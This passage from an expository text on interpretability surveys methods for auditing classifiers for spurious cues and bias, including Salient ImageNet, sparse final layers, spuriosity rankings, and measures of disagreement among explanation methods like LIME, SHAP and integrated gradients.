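$$A_{k}=\sum_{p} a_{k,p}\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial a_{k,p}},$$

where $a_{k,p}$ is the activation of channel $k$ at position $p$. This is gradient × input, applied to a layer inside the network instead of to the pixels. Suppose a channel is active at two positions on a film, with activations of 3 and 1, and the pre-puberty score rises by 0.2 and 0.1 per unit of activation at those positions. The channel's attribution is then 3 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.7.

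The last piece is a heatmap, which appears when the user points at an icon and shows where in the image the icon's channel is active. One of the interfaces uses all three pieces to compare two candidate classes for the same photograph. On a hand radiograph, the auditor would look for a channel that has lettering in its icon, contributes heavily to the pre-puberty class and has a heatmap concentrated on one corner.

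Her conclusion would depend on the icon correctly showing what activates the channel. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues chose GoogLeNet because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful, but they still found some that respond to a mixture of things, such as cats and cars. If the icon shows a cat but a car has activated the channel, the auditor will misread the attribution and the heatmap even if both are accurate. The attributions are also approximate. The researchers acknowledged that many attribution methods seem unreliable, but argued that attribution between neighbouring layers is reliable because the mapping there is almost linear. For their maps over image positions, they altered the gradient to suppress noise and checkerboard patterns, so those maps are somewhat cleaner than the network's real gradients.

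Another problem is that one layer has hundreds of channels. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues estimated that a person would need hours to understand the many channels with slight effects. They used *matrix factorization* to combine channels and positions that are active together into a few groups. However, the groups have to be recomputed for each image, which makes it awkward for an auditor to check whether the same cue matters on hundreds of films.

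They called their interfaces speculative and did not test them on users. They also did not remove the icons, the attributions or the heatmaps to see what users would miss without them. The work offers a good design for combining the outputs, but no evidence that the design helps people find more faults.

### Salient ImageNet

*Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) turns a similar combination into a procedure that crowd workers can carry out. The paper applies it to ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of photographs with about 1,300 training images each.

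The procedure uses only the network's second-to-last layer. In the ResNet-50 used here, that layer has 2,048 units, called *neural features*. The network was adversarially trained, meaning its training images had small alterations designed to fool it. Such networks tend to produce more legible visualizations than ordinary ones.

**Ranking.** The class score is a weighted sum of the neural features plus a constant. The importance of feature $j$ for class $c$ is

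$$IV_{c,j}=\bar r_j(c)\,w_{c,j},$$

where $\bar r_j(c)$ is the feature's mean activation over the training images that the network assigns to the class, and $w_{c,j}$ is its weight in the class score. Because this last step is linear, the product needs no approximation: setting the feature to zero would lower the class score by exactly this much on average. It may lower the scores of rival classes too, so a highly ranked feature is not necessarily one that decides between them. Singla and Feizi kept the five highest-ranked features for each class.

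An earlier method, Barlow, looks for features associated with the model's mistakes. It can miss a spurious feature that helps the model predict correctly, as the hospital tag does as long as it appears on the test films. The importance score avoids this problem because it does not use the model's errors.

For each pair of a class and a feature, people see the five images in the class that activate the feature most, each with a heatmap of the feature's activation. They also see a *feature attack*, which changes the pixels of those five images step by step to raise the activation. A feature attack is a feature visualization that starts from a photograph instead of noise, so the amplified pattern appears in a recognizable scene.

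Each display is meant to make up for the limits of the others. In one example, the images share ground, water and sky, but the heatmap covers only the ground. In another, a cougar stands behind wires and the heatmap covers both, but the feature attack strengthens only the wires, so the feature evidently responds to wires.

Five workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk labelled each feature as focusing on the main object, a separate object or the background. Singla and Feizi counted a feature as spurious for a class if most workers chose a separate object or the background, and as *core* otherwise. They first defined a spurious attribute as one that could disappear without changing the object's label. Workers then marked a dog's limbs as spurious, since a dog without visible limbs is still a dog, so the researchers changed the definition to anything that is not part of the object.

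In this first study, workers labelled 160 of the 1,160 pairs spurious, and 93 of the 232 classes had at least one spurious feature. Spurious features were more common at ranks four and five than at ranks one to three, so listing only five features per class probably misses some.

A label based on five photographs is useful only if the feature responds to the same thing in other images. For each spurious pair of class and feature, the researchers took the 65 images of the class that activated the feature most strongly and showed new workers the top five and bottom five, with heatmaps. For 152 of the 160 pairs, most workers judged that the heatmaps in both sets focused on the same attribute.

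Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, extended the procedure to all 1,000 classes and found 4,370 core and 630 spurious class-feature pairs, with at least one spurious feature in 357 classes. They also made the check harder by using the top 260 images instead of 65. The heatmaps consistently highlighted the same attribute for 96.48% of the core pairs but only 86.83% of the spurious ones, which matter most to an auditor. The other 83 spurious pairs failed the check. A pair that passes has a consistent visual pattern, but the audited model may still make little use of it.

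Whether a feature is spurious also depends on the class. One feature, which probably responds to mountains, is spurious for the classes "Alpine ibex", "ski" and "marmot" but core for "valley" and "volcano". An auditor therefore can't label a feature once and apply that label to every class.

### The class "drake"

For the drake (male duck) class, workers labelled three of the five highest-ranked features core, including one that focuses on the bird's head, and two spurious. The spurious regions included water. Singla and Feizi then tested an ordinary ResNet-50, which classified 95% of the drake training images correctly. For each feature, they took the 65 images that activated it most, added random noise to the region under the heatmap and measured how far accuracy fell.

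The same noise setting put more noise into the spurious regions than into the core regions, because the spurious regions' heatmaps covered more of the image or were more intense. The researchers therefore repeated the test on the core regions with stronger noise, so that the average amount was similar to or greater than that in the spurious regions.

| Feature | Workers' label | Fall in accuracy, same noise setting (points) | Fall in accuracy, comparable amount of noise (points) |
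|---|---|---|---|
| 1113 | Core | 1.5 | 16.9 |
| 1339 | Core | 4.6 | 16.9 |
| 736 | Core | 0.0 | 7.7 |
| 925 | Spurious | 41.5 | 41.5 |
| 341 | Spurious | 46.2 | 46.2 |

Differences in the amount of noise explain part of the original gap, but most of it remains. For feature 341, the 46.2-point fall means the network got 30 fewer of the 65 images right.

Feature 925 is also labelled spurious for several other animals. Adding noise to its regions lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 27.7 points on hippopotamuses, 4.6 on black swans and 3.1 on American coots. People who looked at the displays suspected the feature each time, but they could not have told from the displays alone that the network's reliance on it varied about thirteenfold between drakes and coots.

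One reason for caution is that the displays came from the adversarially trained network and the accuracy figures from the ordinary one. Both networks learned from the same photographs, so they may well have picked up the same cues, but they may not weigh them equally. Singla and colleagues compared 42 models and found that adversarially trained ResNets depended somewhat more on regions outside the object than ordinary ones did. The displays therefore suggest cues to test in the audited model, but can't by themselves count as faithful explanations of it.

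Singla and Feizi did not repeat the labelling without heatmaps or without feature attacks. The closest they came to such a test was counting words in the reasons that workers had to write. There were 5,800 answers, five for each of 1,160 pairs. The word "highlighted", which the study used for heatmaps, appeared more than 1,200 times, and "amplified", which it used for feature attacks, appeared 29 times.

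Workers evidently relied far more on the heatmaps. But the instructions told them to use the amplified images only when a heatmap covered several objects, so a low count was to be expected. The feature attacks may still have settled a few difficult cases, like the cougar and the wires. Testing this would require collecting the labels again with heatmaps alone and counting how many changed, preferably on models with planted faults, so that the right labels were known.

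### LIME and feature visualization over a sparse final layer

Five features out of 2,048 may be too few to represent a model's decision. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, measured how well a model performs with only its most prominent features, and without them. An ordinary ResNet-50 had 74.0% accuracy on ImageNet, which fell to 58.5% when each class was restricted to the ten features with the largest weights. Using all the other features instead gave 55.2%, almost as much. In a sentiment classifier built on the language model BERT, the top five features alone gave 53.1% accuracy, where guessing gives about 50%, and the rest gave 91.3%.

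An auditor who carefully inspected those five features would have learned almost nothing about how the sentiment classifier works, even if every explanation was accurate. The figures don't transfer directly to Salient ImageNet, which ranks features by activation times weight instead of weight alone. Still, they show that a joint display can fail because it leaves out the important features.

Wong and colleagues dealt with this by replacing the final layer. They kept the network's features and fitted new output weights $\beta$ with the *elastic net*, a regression method that penalizes large weights. In its simplest form, it minimizes

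$$\frac{1}{2N}\lVert X\beta+\beta_0-y\rVert_2^2+\lambda\Big[\tfrac{1-\alpha}{2}\lVert\beta\rVert_2^2+\alpha\lVert\beta\rVert_1\Big].$$

Here $X$ contains the features of $N$ training examples, $y$ contains the targets and $\beta_0$ is a constant. The parameter $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the penalty, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between its two parts. The term $\lVert\beta\rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute weights, pushes most weights to exactly zero. About 20 to 30 features per class were enough to reach 72.2% accuracy on ImageNet. The top ten features alone now gave 69.8%, and the remaining features alone gave only 10.8%.

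With so few features left, a person can look at all of them. Wong and colleagues described each one in two ways. They ran LIME on the images that activate the feature most, explaining the feature's activation instead of the class score, so that LIME can show which patches activate it. They also used feature visualization to generate a synthetic picture of the pattern, which may show what in those patches activates the feature. They used an adversarially trained network for the visualizations in their main examples, since those of ordinary networks are often hard to read.

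To test whether people understood the result, the researchers ran about 1,000 tasks on Mechanical Turk. In each task, annotators saw five randomly chosen features that a model used for some class, with their weights, but not the name of the class. They then picked which of three photographs they thought the model would assign to that class with the highest probability. Annotators were right 63.0 ± 3.0% of the time for the sparse layer and 35.6 ± 3.1% for the ordinary dense one. Random guessing would be right 33.3% of the time.

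This large difference is between layers. Wong and colleagues used the same explanation methods in both conditions, so we can't tell from the study whether LIME added anything to feature visualization or vice versa. If anything, the near-chance score for the dense layer is a warning about combining methods, because explanations of the same type were almost useless to people when the explanations covered five features out of a very large number.

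A smaller experiment does provide some evidence about feature visualization. More than 30% of the sparse model's errors on ImageNet can each be corrected by setting a single feature to zero. For such errors, annotators saw the misclassified image with visualizations of the leading features for the true class and the wrongly predicted class, without knowing which was which. They judged the feature behind the wrong prediction to be present in the image 70.7% of the time, compared with 16.6% for a random feature. The visualizations therefore helped people see what might have misled the model. The experiment did not test LIME patches in their place, so it can't show which method would have helped more.

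### A biased toxicity classifier

A drawback of the sparse layer is that the auditor is now explaining a different model. Wong and colleagues encountered this problem with classifiers that label internet comments as toxic. An earlier BERT model was known to treat mentions of identity groups as evidence of toxicity, and other researchers had trained a second version to remove this bias.

For text, Wong and colleagues used LIME to produce word clouds. In the first model, with its new sparse layer, words for nationalities, religions and sexual identities made up 27% of the clouds for features that detect toxicity. In the supposedly corrected model, they made up 43% of the clouds for features that count against toxicity and no longer appeared as evidence for it.

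The researchers then added the word "christianity" to the end of toxic comments that the corrected model with its sparse layer had labelled correctly. The label flipped to non-toxic 74.4% of the time. On the same comments, the corrected model with its original dense layer gave a non-toxic label 62.2% of the time. The dense model therefore had the bias too, although the sparse model exaggerated it. The size of the effect is harder to judge, because at least some of the flips were small changes close to the threshold of 0.5. In the three printed examples, the toxicity score fell from 0.51 or 0.52 to between 0.45 and 0.49.

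This case helps in judging the combination because it did not involve feature visualization. LIME and the layer's weights were enough to raise the suspicion, and a simple edit to the text confirmed it. Feature visualization probably adds more for images than for text, because a patch of an image may contain several things at once, while words can simply be read.

### Comparing the highest and lowest images

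*Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) added another display to the Salient ImageNet procedure, showing the images in a class that activate a feature *least*. This helps reveal cues without a definite location, such as a person's race or gender. Singla and Feizi had pointed out that heatmaps and feature attacks may not reveal such cues.

Wang and colleagues take their example from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs that researchers use to test whether models classify hair colour by irrelevant cues. They found features for "blond hair" and "brown hair" whose heatmaps covered the face instead of the hair. The heatmaps did not show which aspect of the face mattered, which could have been expression, make-up, age or something else. The people in the highest-ranked images appeared to be of one race and those in the lowest-ranked images of another. Wang and colleagues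 concluded that a model might associate brown skin with brown hair and fail on blond people with brown skin.

CelebA's known spurious feature was gender, so here the joint displays suggested a fault that the researchers had not started from. This also informally supports adding the images, since the heatmap without them would only have highlighted the face. A proper test would compare how often people name the cue with and without the lowest-ranked images.

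Wang and colleagues also made the procedure much faster for new tasks. Adversarial training is demanding, particularly with little data, so they kept the features of a network already adversarially trained on ImageNet and fitted only a new linear layer, which takes minutes. On UTKFace, a collection of face photographs, this revealed suits and ties as a cue for the class "male" and the colour pink as a cue for "female".

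The shortcut moves the explanation even further from the model under audit, because the auditor now inspects a linear layer that she has just fitted herself. It can reveal only those cues that ImageNet features happen to encode. Wang and colleagues accept this and treat the procedure mainly as a way of studying the training data, on the grounds that any model trained on those data will probably learn the same shortcuts. They have some evidence for this. For each ImageNet class with a spurious feature, they ranked the images by *spuriosity*,

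$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal S(c)|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal S(c)}\frac{r_i(x)-\mu_{ic}}{\sigma_{ic}},$$

where $\mathcal S(c)$ is the set of features that people labelled spurious for class $c$, $r_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$ on image $x$, and $\mu_{ic}$ and $\sigma_{ic}$ are the mean and standard deviation of that activation within the class. They then measured how much less accurate a model was on the lowest-ranked images than on the highest-ranked ones. Across 89 models, the classes with large gaps tended to be the same.

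By this measure, adversarially trained models relied on spurious cues the least, which seems to contradict the finding by Singla and colleagues that adversarial training made ResNets depend on them more. The two groups used different tests, however. One compared natural images with and without the cue, and the other added noise to parts of an image. It is therefore unclear whether displays from an adversarially trained network overstate or understate how much an ordinary network relies on a cue.

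The procedure needs a person to interpret each feature, but Wang and colleagues describe ways to avoid this, including automating the interpretation and using a model trained on both text and images to locate a cue inside the network from a written description. Searching by description would save labour on a large audit, but someone has to write the description, so the method is better suited to suspected faults than to unknown ones.

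### Text markers on radiographs

Medical images contain such cues. As Singla and colleagues recount, DeGrave and colleagues found in 2021 that a network trained to detect COVID-19 on chest radiographs relied on text markers on the films. They also suggest that the pneumonia network studied by Zech and colleagues could have recognized hospitals by a metal token that technicians place in the picture.

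Text markers are a relatively easy case for joint displays. A heatmap can isolate them because they have a location, and a feature attack can amplify them because they have a distinctive shape. They also lie outside the anatomy, so a layperson could label them as a separate object. If a network instead recognizes a hospital by the typical exposure of its films, the heatmap may spread over the whole image. Comparing the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked films would then be the most promising approach, though someone would still have to notice the difference in exposure. If the cue lies within the lungs or the hand, a radiologist is needed to judge whether it is spurious.

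For the bone-age network, the auditor could rank the last layer's features for the pre-puberty class and look at the top five or, better, the top twenty. For each feature, she would put the films that activate it most in one row and those that activate it least in another, with heatmaps. If her collection includes tagged films and one of these features responds to the tag, tagged films should fill one row and be missing from the other.

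If none of her films carries a tag, only the feature attack could still reveal the fault, by drawing letter-like marks on an untagged hand. The studies described here did not test this case.

### Three attribution tools on tabular data

Tabular data has no pictures to synthesize, and columns such as "sex" or "hours per week" already have names. Methods can be run together by comparing the scores they give to the same columns. *On Detecting Biased Predictions with Post-hoc Explanation Methods* (Ruggeri, Dethise and Canini, 2023) does this with LIME, SHAP and Anchors. Anchors, another model-agnostic tool, returns a short list of the most influential features instead of a weight for each one.

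Neural networks were trained on two standard data sets. One, UCI Adult, is used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the other is used to predict whether someone is a good credit risk. Both are known to contain bias against women, where "bias" means worse treatment of a group.

The tools explained the income model differently. In LIME's explanations, being male always counted towards a high income and being female towards a low one. In SHAP's, being male also always counted towards a high income, but being female sometimes counted towards a high income and sometimes towards a low one. Ruggeri and colleagues took this to mean that the model favoured men more than it penalized women. The trend in LIME's weights for hours worked even reversed when the researchers changed how LIME grouped numerical values. Features that Anchors selected had above-average weights in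 SHAP but below-average weights in LIME.

Random sampling is unlikely to explain these differences, because the tools still disagreed after the researchers raised the number of samples until the weights stopped changing. This took about 50,000 samples for LIME and 300 for SHAP. The low figure for SHAP is expected, since eight features have only 2⁸ = 256 subsets, and 300 samples are enough to cover them all.

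The researchers used two definitions of bias to test whether any of the tools could pick out individual biased predictions. Under *counterfactual fairness*, a prediction is biased if it changes when the person's sex is switched, along with "husband" or "wife" where the data include it. This identified 386 of the income model's predictions and 28 of the credit model's. Under *fairness through awareness*, a prediction is biased if similar people receive different ones. This identified between 1 and 44 predictions, depending on how the researchers defined "similar".

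None of the tools picked out the predictions that were biased under fairness through awareness. SHAP's weights separated some of the predictions that changed with sex from the rest, but LIME and Anchors did not. In the income model, the weight that separated them was the one for hours worked, not the one for sex, so an auditor who checked only the weight for sex could have missed the pattern. Ruggeri and colleagues showed the separation in a scatter plot but did not report what share of the biased predictions it identified or how many false positives it produced.

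Their study reports each tool's results separately, so it comes closer than the image studies to showing what each component contributes. On this task, only SHAP gave a useful signal, and an auditor who trusted a warning only if two of the three tools supported it would have discarded that signal. Running all three would still have made sense if she didn't know in advance which would work, but she would have needed another way to tell that SHAP was the one to follow.

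The researchers identified the biased predictions by switching each person's sex and running the model again, which takes little computation. This test also revealed bias that the group statistics didn't show. When they trained the income model on data with equal numbers of men and women and equal rates of high income, it gave the best balance of accuracy and low measured discrimination, but switching sex changed 1,486 predictions, almost four times as many as before.

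## Measuring disagreement and settling it

The three tools that Ruggeri and colleagues ran on the income model gave conflicting results about women, working hours and which features mattered most. To compare such conflicts, an auditor needs a number for each, and that number depends on what she counts as a disagreement.

Krishna and colleagues asked 25 data scientists what they counted as disagreement between explanations. Of the 25, 21 had often encountered conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Most looked at the top five to ten features and saw a conflict if two methods listed different ones. In addition, 19 cared whether a feature counted for or against the prediction, 18 cared about the order of the top features, and 16 checked the order of particular features, such as salary and credit score. But 24 thought the sizes of the scores could not be compared between methods, since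 LIME returns the weights of a linear model and SHAP returns shares of a prediction.

### Six measures and a loan application

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures, which use the scores only to rank features and to read off their signs. Let $T_A$ be the $k$ features with the largest scores under method A, ignoring signs, and $T_B$ the same for method B. *Feature agreement* is the share of top features that the two methods have in common:

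$$\frac{|T_A\cap T_B|}{k}.$$

Stricter measures count only some of these common features and still divide by $k$. *Rank agreement* counts a feature only if it has the same position in both rankings, *sign agreement* only if it has the same sign, and *signed rank agreement* only if it has both.

The remaining measures apply to any $m$ features that the user chooses. *Rank correlation* is Spearman's coefficient,

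$$1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the positions of feature $i$ in the two rankings. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. *Pairwise rank agreement* is the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order.

Suppose a model scores a loan application using three features, and two methods explain the score as follows. The numbers are invented.

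| Feature | Method A | Position in A | Method B | Position in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 1 |
| Age | 0.3 | 2 | −0.1 | 3 |
| Postcode | 0.2 | 3 | 0.3 | 2 |

With $k=3$, both lists contain all three features, so feature agreement is 3/3. Only income has the same position in both, so rank agreement is 1/3. Income and postcode have the same sign in both lists, but age does not, so sign agreement is 2/3. Signed rank agreement is 1/3, because only income matches in both position and sign. The rank correlation is 0.5, and pairwise rank agreement is 2/3.

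The auditor could therefore report complete agreement or agreement on one feature in three, and both reports would be accurate. The result also depends on $k$. With $k=1$ all four top-feature measures equal 1, and with $k=2$ they all equal 1/2, because the top two features are income and age for method A but income and postcode for method B. Feature agreement returns to 1 at $k=3$ because there are only three features.

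The right measure depends on the suspected fault. If the concern is that postcode stands in for ethnicity, the two explanations barely conflict, since both give postcode a positive score and so both are a reason to test it. If the concern is that the model treats older applicants worse, the conflict matters, because the explanations disagree on whether age's score is positive or negative. An average over all features hides this difference.

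Rank agreement can also be zero when two methods disagree only mildly. If one method orders five features as a, b, c, d, e and another as e, a, b, c, d, every feature has a different rank, so rank agreement is zero, even though the methods order six of the ten pairs the same way. Krishna and colleagues also describe a version that gives partial credit to features whose ranks differ only a little.

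### Six methods on four data sets

Krishna and colleagues then compared six explanation methods: the gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient × input, integrated gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP. They used two tabular data sets. COMPAS describes 4,937 criminal defendants by seven features, and the task is to predict whether a commercial program rated each defendant a high or low risk of reoffending. German Credit describes 1,000 loan applicants by 20 features. The researchers trained a logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest and gradient-boosted trees on each data set. The two tree-based models have no gradients, so the researchers applied only LIME and KernelSHAP to them. They also tested a neural network that classifies news sentences by topic, and the image classifier ResNet-18.

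For the tabular data, they raised the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing. KernelSHAP on COMPAS used all 2⁷ = 128 combinations of features, so it had no sampling error. Random noise can therefore explain little of the disagreement they found there.

For the neural network on COMPAS, with $k=5$, feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement were somewhat higher than the other measures. The way the measures are calculated explains at least part of this difference. Any two sets of five features out of seven share at least three, so feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6. Two random rankings would average 5/7, or about 0.71, on feature agreement and 0.5 on pairwise rank agreement, but only 1/7 on rank agreement. A feature agreement of 70% on a data set with so few features is therefore no evidence that the methods have anything in common.

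Rank correlation is easier to interpret because it averages zero for random rankings. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, it was negative for several defendants, meaning that one method tended to rank features high when the other ranked them low.

Among the gradient methods, the gradient consistently agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. This split matches the clusters that Han and colleagues found on the life-expectancy data. It also appeared for logistic regression, a model simple enough that anyone can read its weights, so the two pairs must disagree because they measure different things, not because the model is complex.

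Disagreement was stronger on German Credit than on COMPAS, and the researchers suggest that this is because more features give explanations more ways to disagree. That is plausible, but the measure also contributes, because the average rank agreement of two random rankings falls from 1/7 with COMPAS's seven features to 1/20 with German Credit's twenty. Disagreement was also at least as strong for the neural network as for logistic regression, which fits the researchers' suggestion that complex models are harder to summarize.

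For news sentences, they set $k$ to 11, a quarter of the average sentence length. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, compared with an average of about 0.02 for random rankings of 44 words. Gradient and gradient × input, which disagreed strongly on tabular data, reached a feature agreement of 0.61 here, compared with 0.25 expected by chance. An auditor therefore can't assume that two methods that agree on sentences will also agree on tables.

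The image results depend heavily on what counts as a feature. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored pixels, had one of 0.001. The two model-agnostic methods, LIME and KernelSHAP, scored the same patches, taken from hand-drawn outlines of objects, so there were probably only a few per photograph to disagree about. Their higher agreement therefore doesn't show that they are more faithful.

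### LIME, RISE and SHAP on mammograms

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Breast Tumour Classification*, Rafferty, Nenutil and Rajan compared explanations with one another and with radiologists' judgment. They trained a network to classify tumours in breast X-rays as benign or malignant, and it classified 54 of 56 test images correctly. They explained its output for all 56 with LIME, SHAP and RISE. RISE multiplies the image by many random masks, runs the model on each masked copy, and adds up the masks, weighting each by the model's output. Pixels that were visible when the output was high get high scores.

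For each image, the researchers counted the pixels in LIME's six most important patches and took the same number of top pixels from RISE and SHAP. On average, LIME and RISE shared 28% of these pixels, LIME and SHAP 25%, and RISE and SHAP 22%. All three methods shared 9%. How poor this agreement is depends on how much of the image the six patches cover, because larger selections overlap more by chance. If the patches covered a quarter of the image, two random selections of that size would share 25% of their pixels on average.

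When the methods were compared by how they ranked the pixels, a different pair was closest. Kendall's tau, another rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1, averaged 0.15 for LIME and SHAP over the whole image but less than 0.01 for the other two pairs. Rafferty and colleagues attribute this to LIME and SHAP both giving a single score to all the pixels in a patch. But the two methods used different patches. The researchers tuned LIME to divide the image into many small patches and left SHAP's division at its default, so some of the disagreement may come from this setting.

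Two radiologists then scored the explanations of ten mammograms from 0 (completely different from their own opinion) to 3 (in complete agreement with it). The averages of their individual scores are as follows.

| Method | First radiologist | Second radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| RISE | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| SHAP | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Neither radiologist gave any explanation a 3. Rafferty and colleagues conclude that RISE did marginally best, but only the first radiologist's ratings support this. The second rated SHAP higher, and ten images are too few to show which method is better.

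The low scores show that the explanations located the tumours poorly. They do not show that the explanations misrepresented the network, which may not have been relying on the tumours. On some images, usually of irregularly shaped breasts, all three methods highlighted the background outside the breast. Because the network was so accurate, the researchers assumed that the explanations were at fault, and they list this assumption among the limits of their study. The assumption is shaky because the pneumonia network that Zech and colleagues trained was also accurate on new images from familiar hospitals. An auditor should check whether changing the background changes the network's output. Agreement among the three methods is not enough to show that the network uses the background, because all three work by hiding parts of the image and may share an error.

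### How practitioners choose

To find out what people do about such conflicts, Krishna and colleagues recruited another 25 participants, 13 from universities and 12 from companies. Each saw five pairs of explanations for the COMPAS neural network's predictions, said how far the two explanations in each pair agreed, and chose which one to rely on. In 68% of the answers, participants said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers had chosen the defendant for each pair of methods whose two rankings correlated best. If so, the methods would disagree more on a typical prediction.

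When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time it was offered and gradient × input only 7.0% of the time. They answered "it depends" in 38% of cases. Few of the reasons they gave concerned the model being explained. A third were about the method's reputation, such as its theory or how recently it was published. Another 32% were that one explanation fitted their intuition better, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

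The 14 participants who had met such conflicts in their own work were hardly more systematic. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving the conflict, and two proposed measuring faithfulness. The paper reports that 86% of practitioners rely on ad hoc heuristics or are unsure what to do, a figure that represents 12 of these 14 people. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* reports that measures of faithfulness also conflict with one another, so practitioners who use them must still choose among them.

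Choosing by intuition is particularly risky in an audit. One participant noticed that gradient × input gave weight only to age and race, which "could be a sign of a biased underlying data distribution". Auditors run explanation methods to find leads like this. An auditor who prefers whichever explanation matches what a sensible model would do will tend to discard the one that exposes a fault. With the bone-age network, she would wrongly keep the map that highlights the growth plates because the one that highlights a corner of the film looks broken.

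*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead proposes training the model so that its explanations agree. The developer can then set the amount of disagreement like any other training parameter. This may be convenient for someone building a new model, but an auditor has to explain the model she has received. Agreement produced this way also would not show that a model is sound, because a network could rely on a hospital tag and still have explanations that all agree.

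### Rerunning one method to find the cause

Before asking why two methods disagree, the auditor should rerun each one, changing one thing each time, to see how much its own results vary.

*Sampling noise* is the easiest cause to check. LIME, RISE, SmoothGrad and, when there are many features, KernelSHAP all use random samples. She runs LIME twice on the same film, changing only the random seed. If the two runs share three of their top five patches, and LIME and KernelSHAP also share three, she has no reason yet to think the methods differ. She can take more samples and compare again. Random error typically shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many.

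She then tests the *settings*: the division into patches, the width of LIME's weighting, and the amount of noise in SmoothGrad. She changes one, keeps the seed fixed, and measures the agreement between the old and new explanations. If moving the patch boundaries changes LIME's top five as much as switching to KernelSHAP does, she should give both methods the same patches before comparing them.

The choice of patches can affect whether two methods disagree, even when both use the same patches. On the film with two redundant tags, occlusion gave each tag a score of zero and KernelSHAP gave each 0.35. If one patch contains both tags, covering it lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.20, and both methods give the patch 0.70. The disagreement came from an interaction, meaning that the effect of one tag depended on whether the other was present, and it disappears once both tags are in the same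 patch. *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping* studies mathematically how explanation methods disagree when features are grouped like this. With the larger patch, however, the auditor can no longer see how the effect divides between the tags.

The *baseline* can reverse the sign of a score. Suppose a loan model adds 0.02 points for every thousand dollars of income, and the applicant earns 30 thousand. With a baseline of zero income, integrated gradients and Shapley values both give income a score of 0.02 × 30 = 0.6. If the baseline is an average applicant who earns 50 thousand, both give 0.02 × (30 − 50) = −0.4, because she earns less than the average. One data scientist told Krishna and colleagues about two explanations of a loan denial that disagreed on whether a bankruptcy counted towards the denial or against it, and concluded that only one of them supported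 trusting the prediction. A difference in baselines could produce such a conflict even if both explanations were correct. An auditor can test for this by rerunning integrated gradients on the same input with another baseline, such as grey instead of black for an image, and seeing which scores change.

If two methods still disagree after she has used enough samples and matched the patches and baseline, they probably measure different things. She can check this by fitting a logistic regression to the same table and running both methods on it. If they disagree about as much there, she can attribute much of the conflict to their definitions, because the logistic regression's weights are visible. This check is less useful for images, where a linear model of the pixels usually fits too poorly for a fair comparison.

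### Unstable explanations and two correct answers

How the auditor should interpret a disagreement depends on the results of these reruns. If two runs of LIME on the same film disagree, the explanation is unstable, and she should not base a suspicion on either run. More samples may fix this. If the explanation instead changes whenever she adds a little noise to the film, more samples may not help, because the network's output may vary sharply around that film. If so, the instability comes from the model, and she would want to know whether the prediction changes too.

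Disagreement is more useful when both explanations are stable. Suppose that SmoothGrad consistently leaves the hospital tag dark while KernelSHAP consistently gives it a large score. Both can be right, because SmoothGrad measures the effect of small changes to the tag and KernelSHAP estimates the effect of removing it. The tag may raise the pre-puberty score, but with an effect that has levelled off. If so, dimming the tag slightly should leave the output almost unchanged, and removing it should lower the output a lot. If neither change affects the output, this interpretation is wrong and the KernelSHAP score needs another explanation, such as the unnatural look of films with greyed-out patches.

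The studies by Krishna and colleagues and Rafferty and colleagues did not test whether low agreement between methods helps to find faults, since neither used models with planted faults. Low agreement can be normal for a given pair of methods. The gradient and integrated gradients, for example, disagree strongly even on a logistic regression. A film might deserve attention if two methods disagree on it much more than they usually do. Inspecting the films with the lowest agreement first would also leave until last a film on which every method highlights the tag, even though that film shows the fault best.

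### Dissenting explanations

Showing people a conflict may also change how readily they accept a model's output. Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) tested this in *Dissenting Explanations*, using explanations from two different models. A *dissenting explanation*, as they define it, explains a second model's prediction when that prediction contradicts the first model's.

Participants judged whether hotel reviews were real or fake. The main model, a linear classifier, was 87% accurate, and a neural network trained on the same data was 79% accurate. The researchers picked 20 reviews on which the two models disagreed. The main model was right about 12 and wrong about 8. *Overreliance* was the share of those 8 wrong predictions that a participant accepted.

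Everyone saw the main model's predictions for the same 20 reviews, but the explanations differed between four groups:

- no explanation;
- the words that LIME found to support the prediction;
- those words, followed by the neural network's opposite prediction and the words that supported it;
- the words for and against the prediction, all from LIME's explanation of the main model.

The study had 178 participants, about 45 per group, after excluding people who failed attention checks. People who saw the dissenting explanation relied on wrong predictions significantly less than people who saw only the supporting words (p < 0.001) and people who saw the main model's words for and against its prediction (p = 0.009). The second comparison suggests that the effect doesn't come merely from having more to read or from seeing evidence on both sides. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the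 groups.

Reingold and colleagues present this as a reduction in overreliance without a loss of accuracy, which is true, but accuracy hardly improved either. A participant who rejects two more wrong predictions gets two more reviews right, so her accuracy can stay the same only if she also rejects about two more correct predictions. The results suggest that participants did roughly this. Another 45 people did the task without a model's help and were right 61% of the time. Their answers matched the model's with a Cohen's kappa of 0.115, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Kappa was 0.34 for people who saw a single explanation, but for people who saw the dissenting explanation it was close to that of the group without help. They had apparently gone back to their own judgment, which was about as good as the model's on these reviews.

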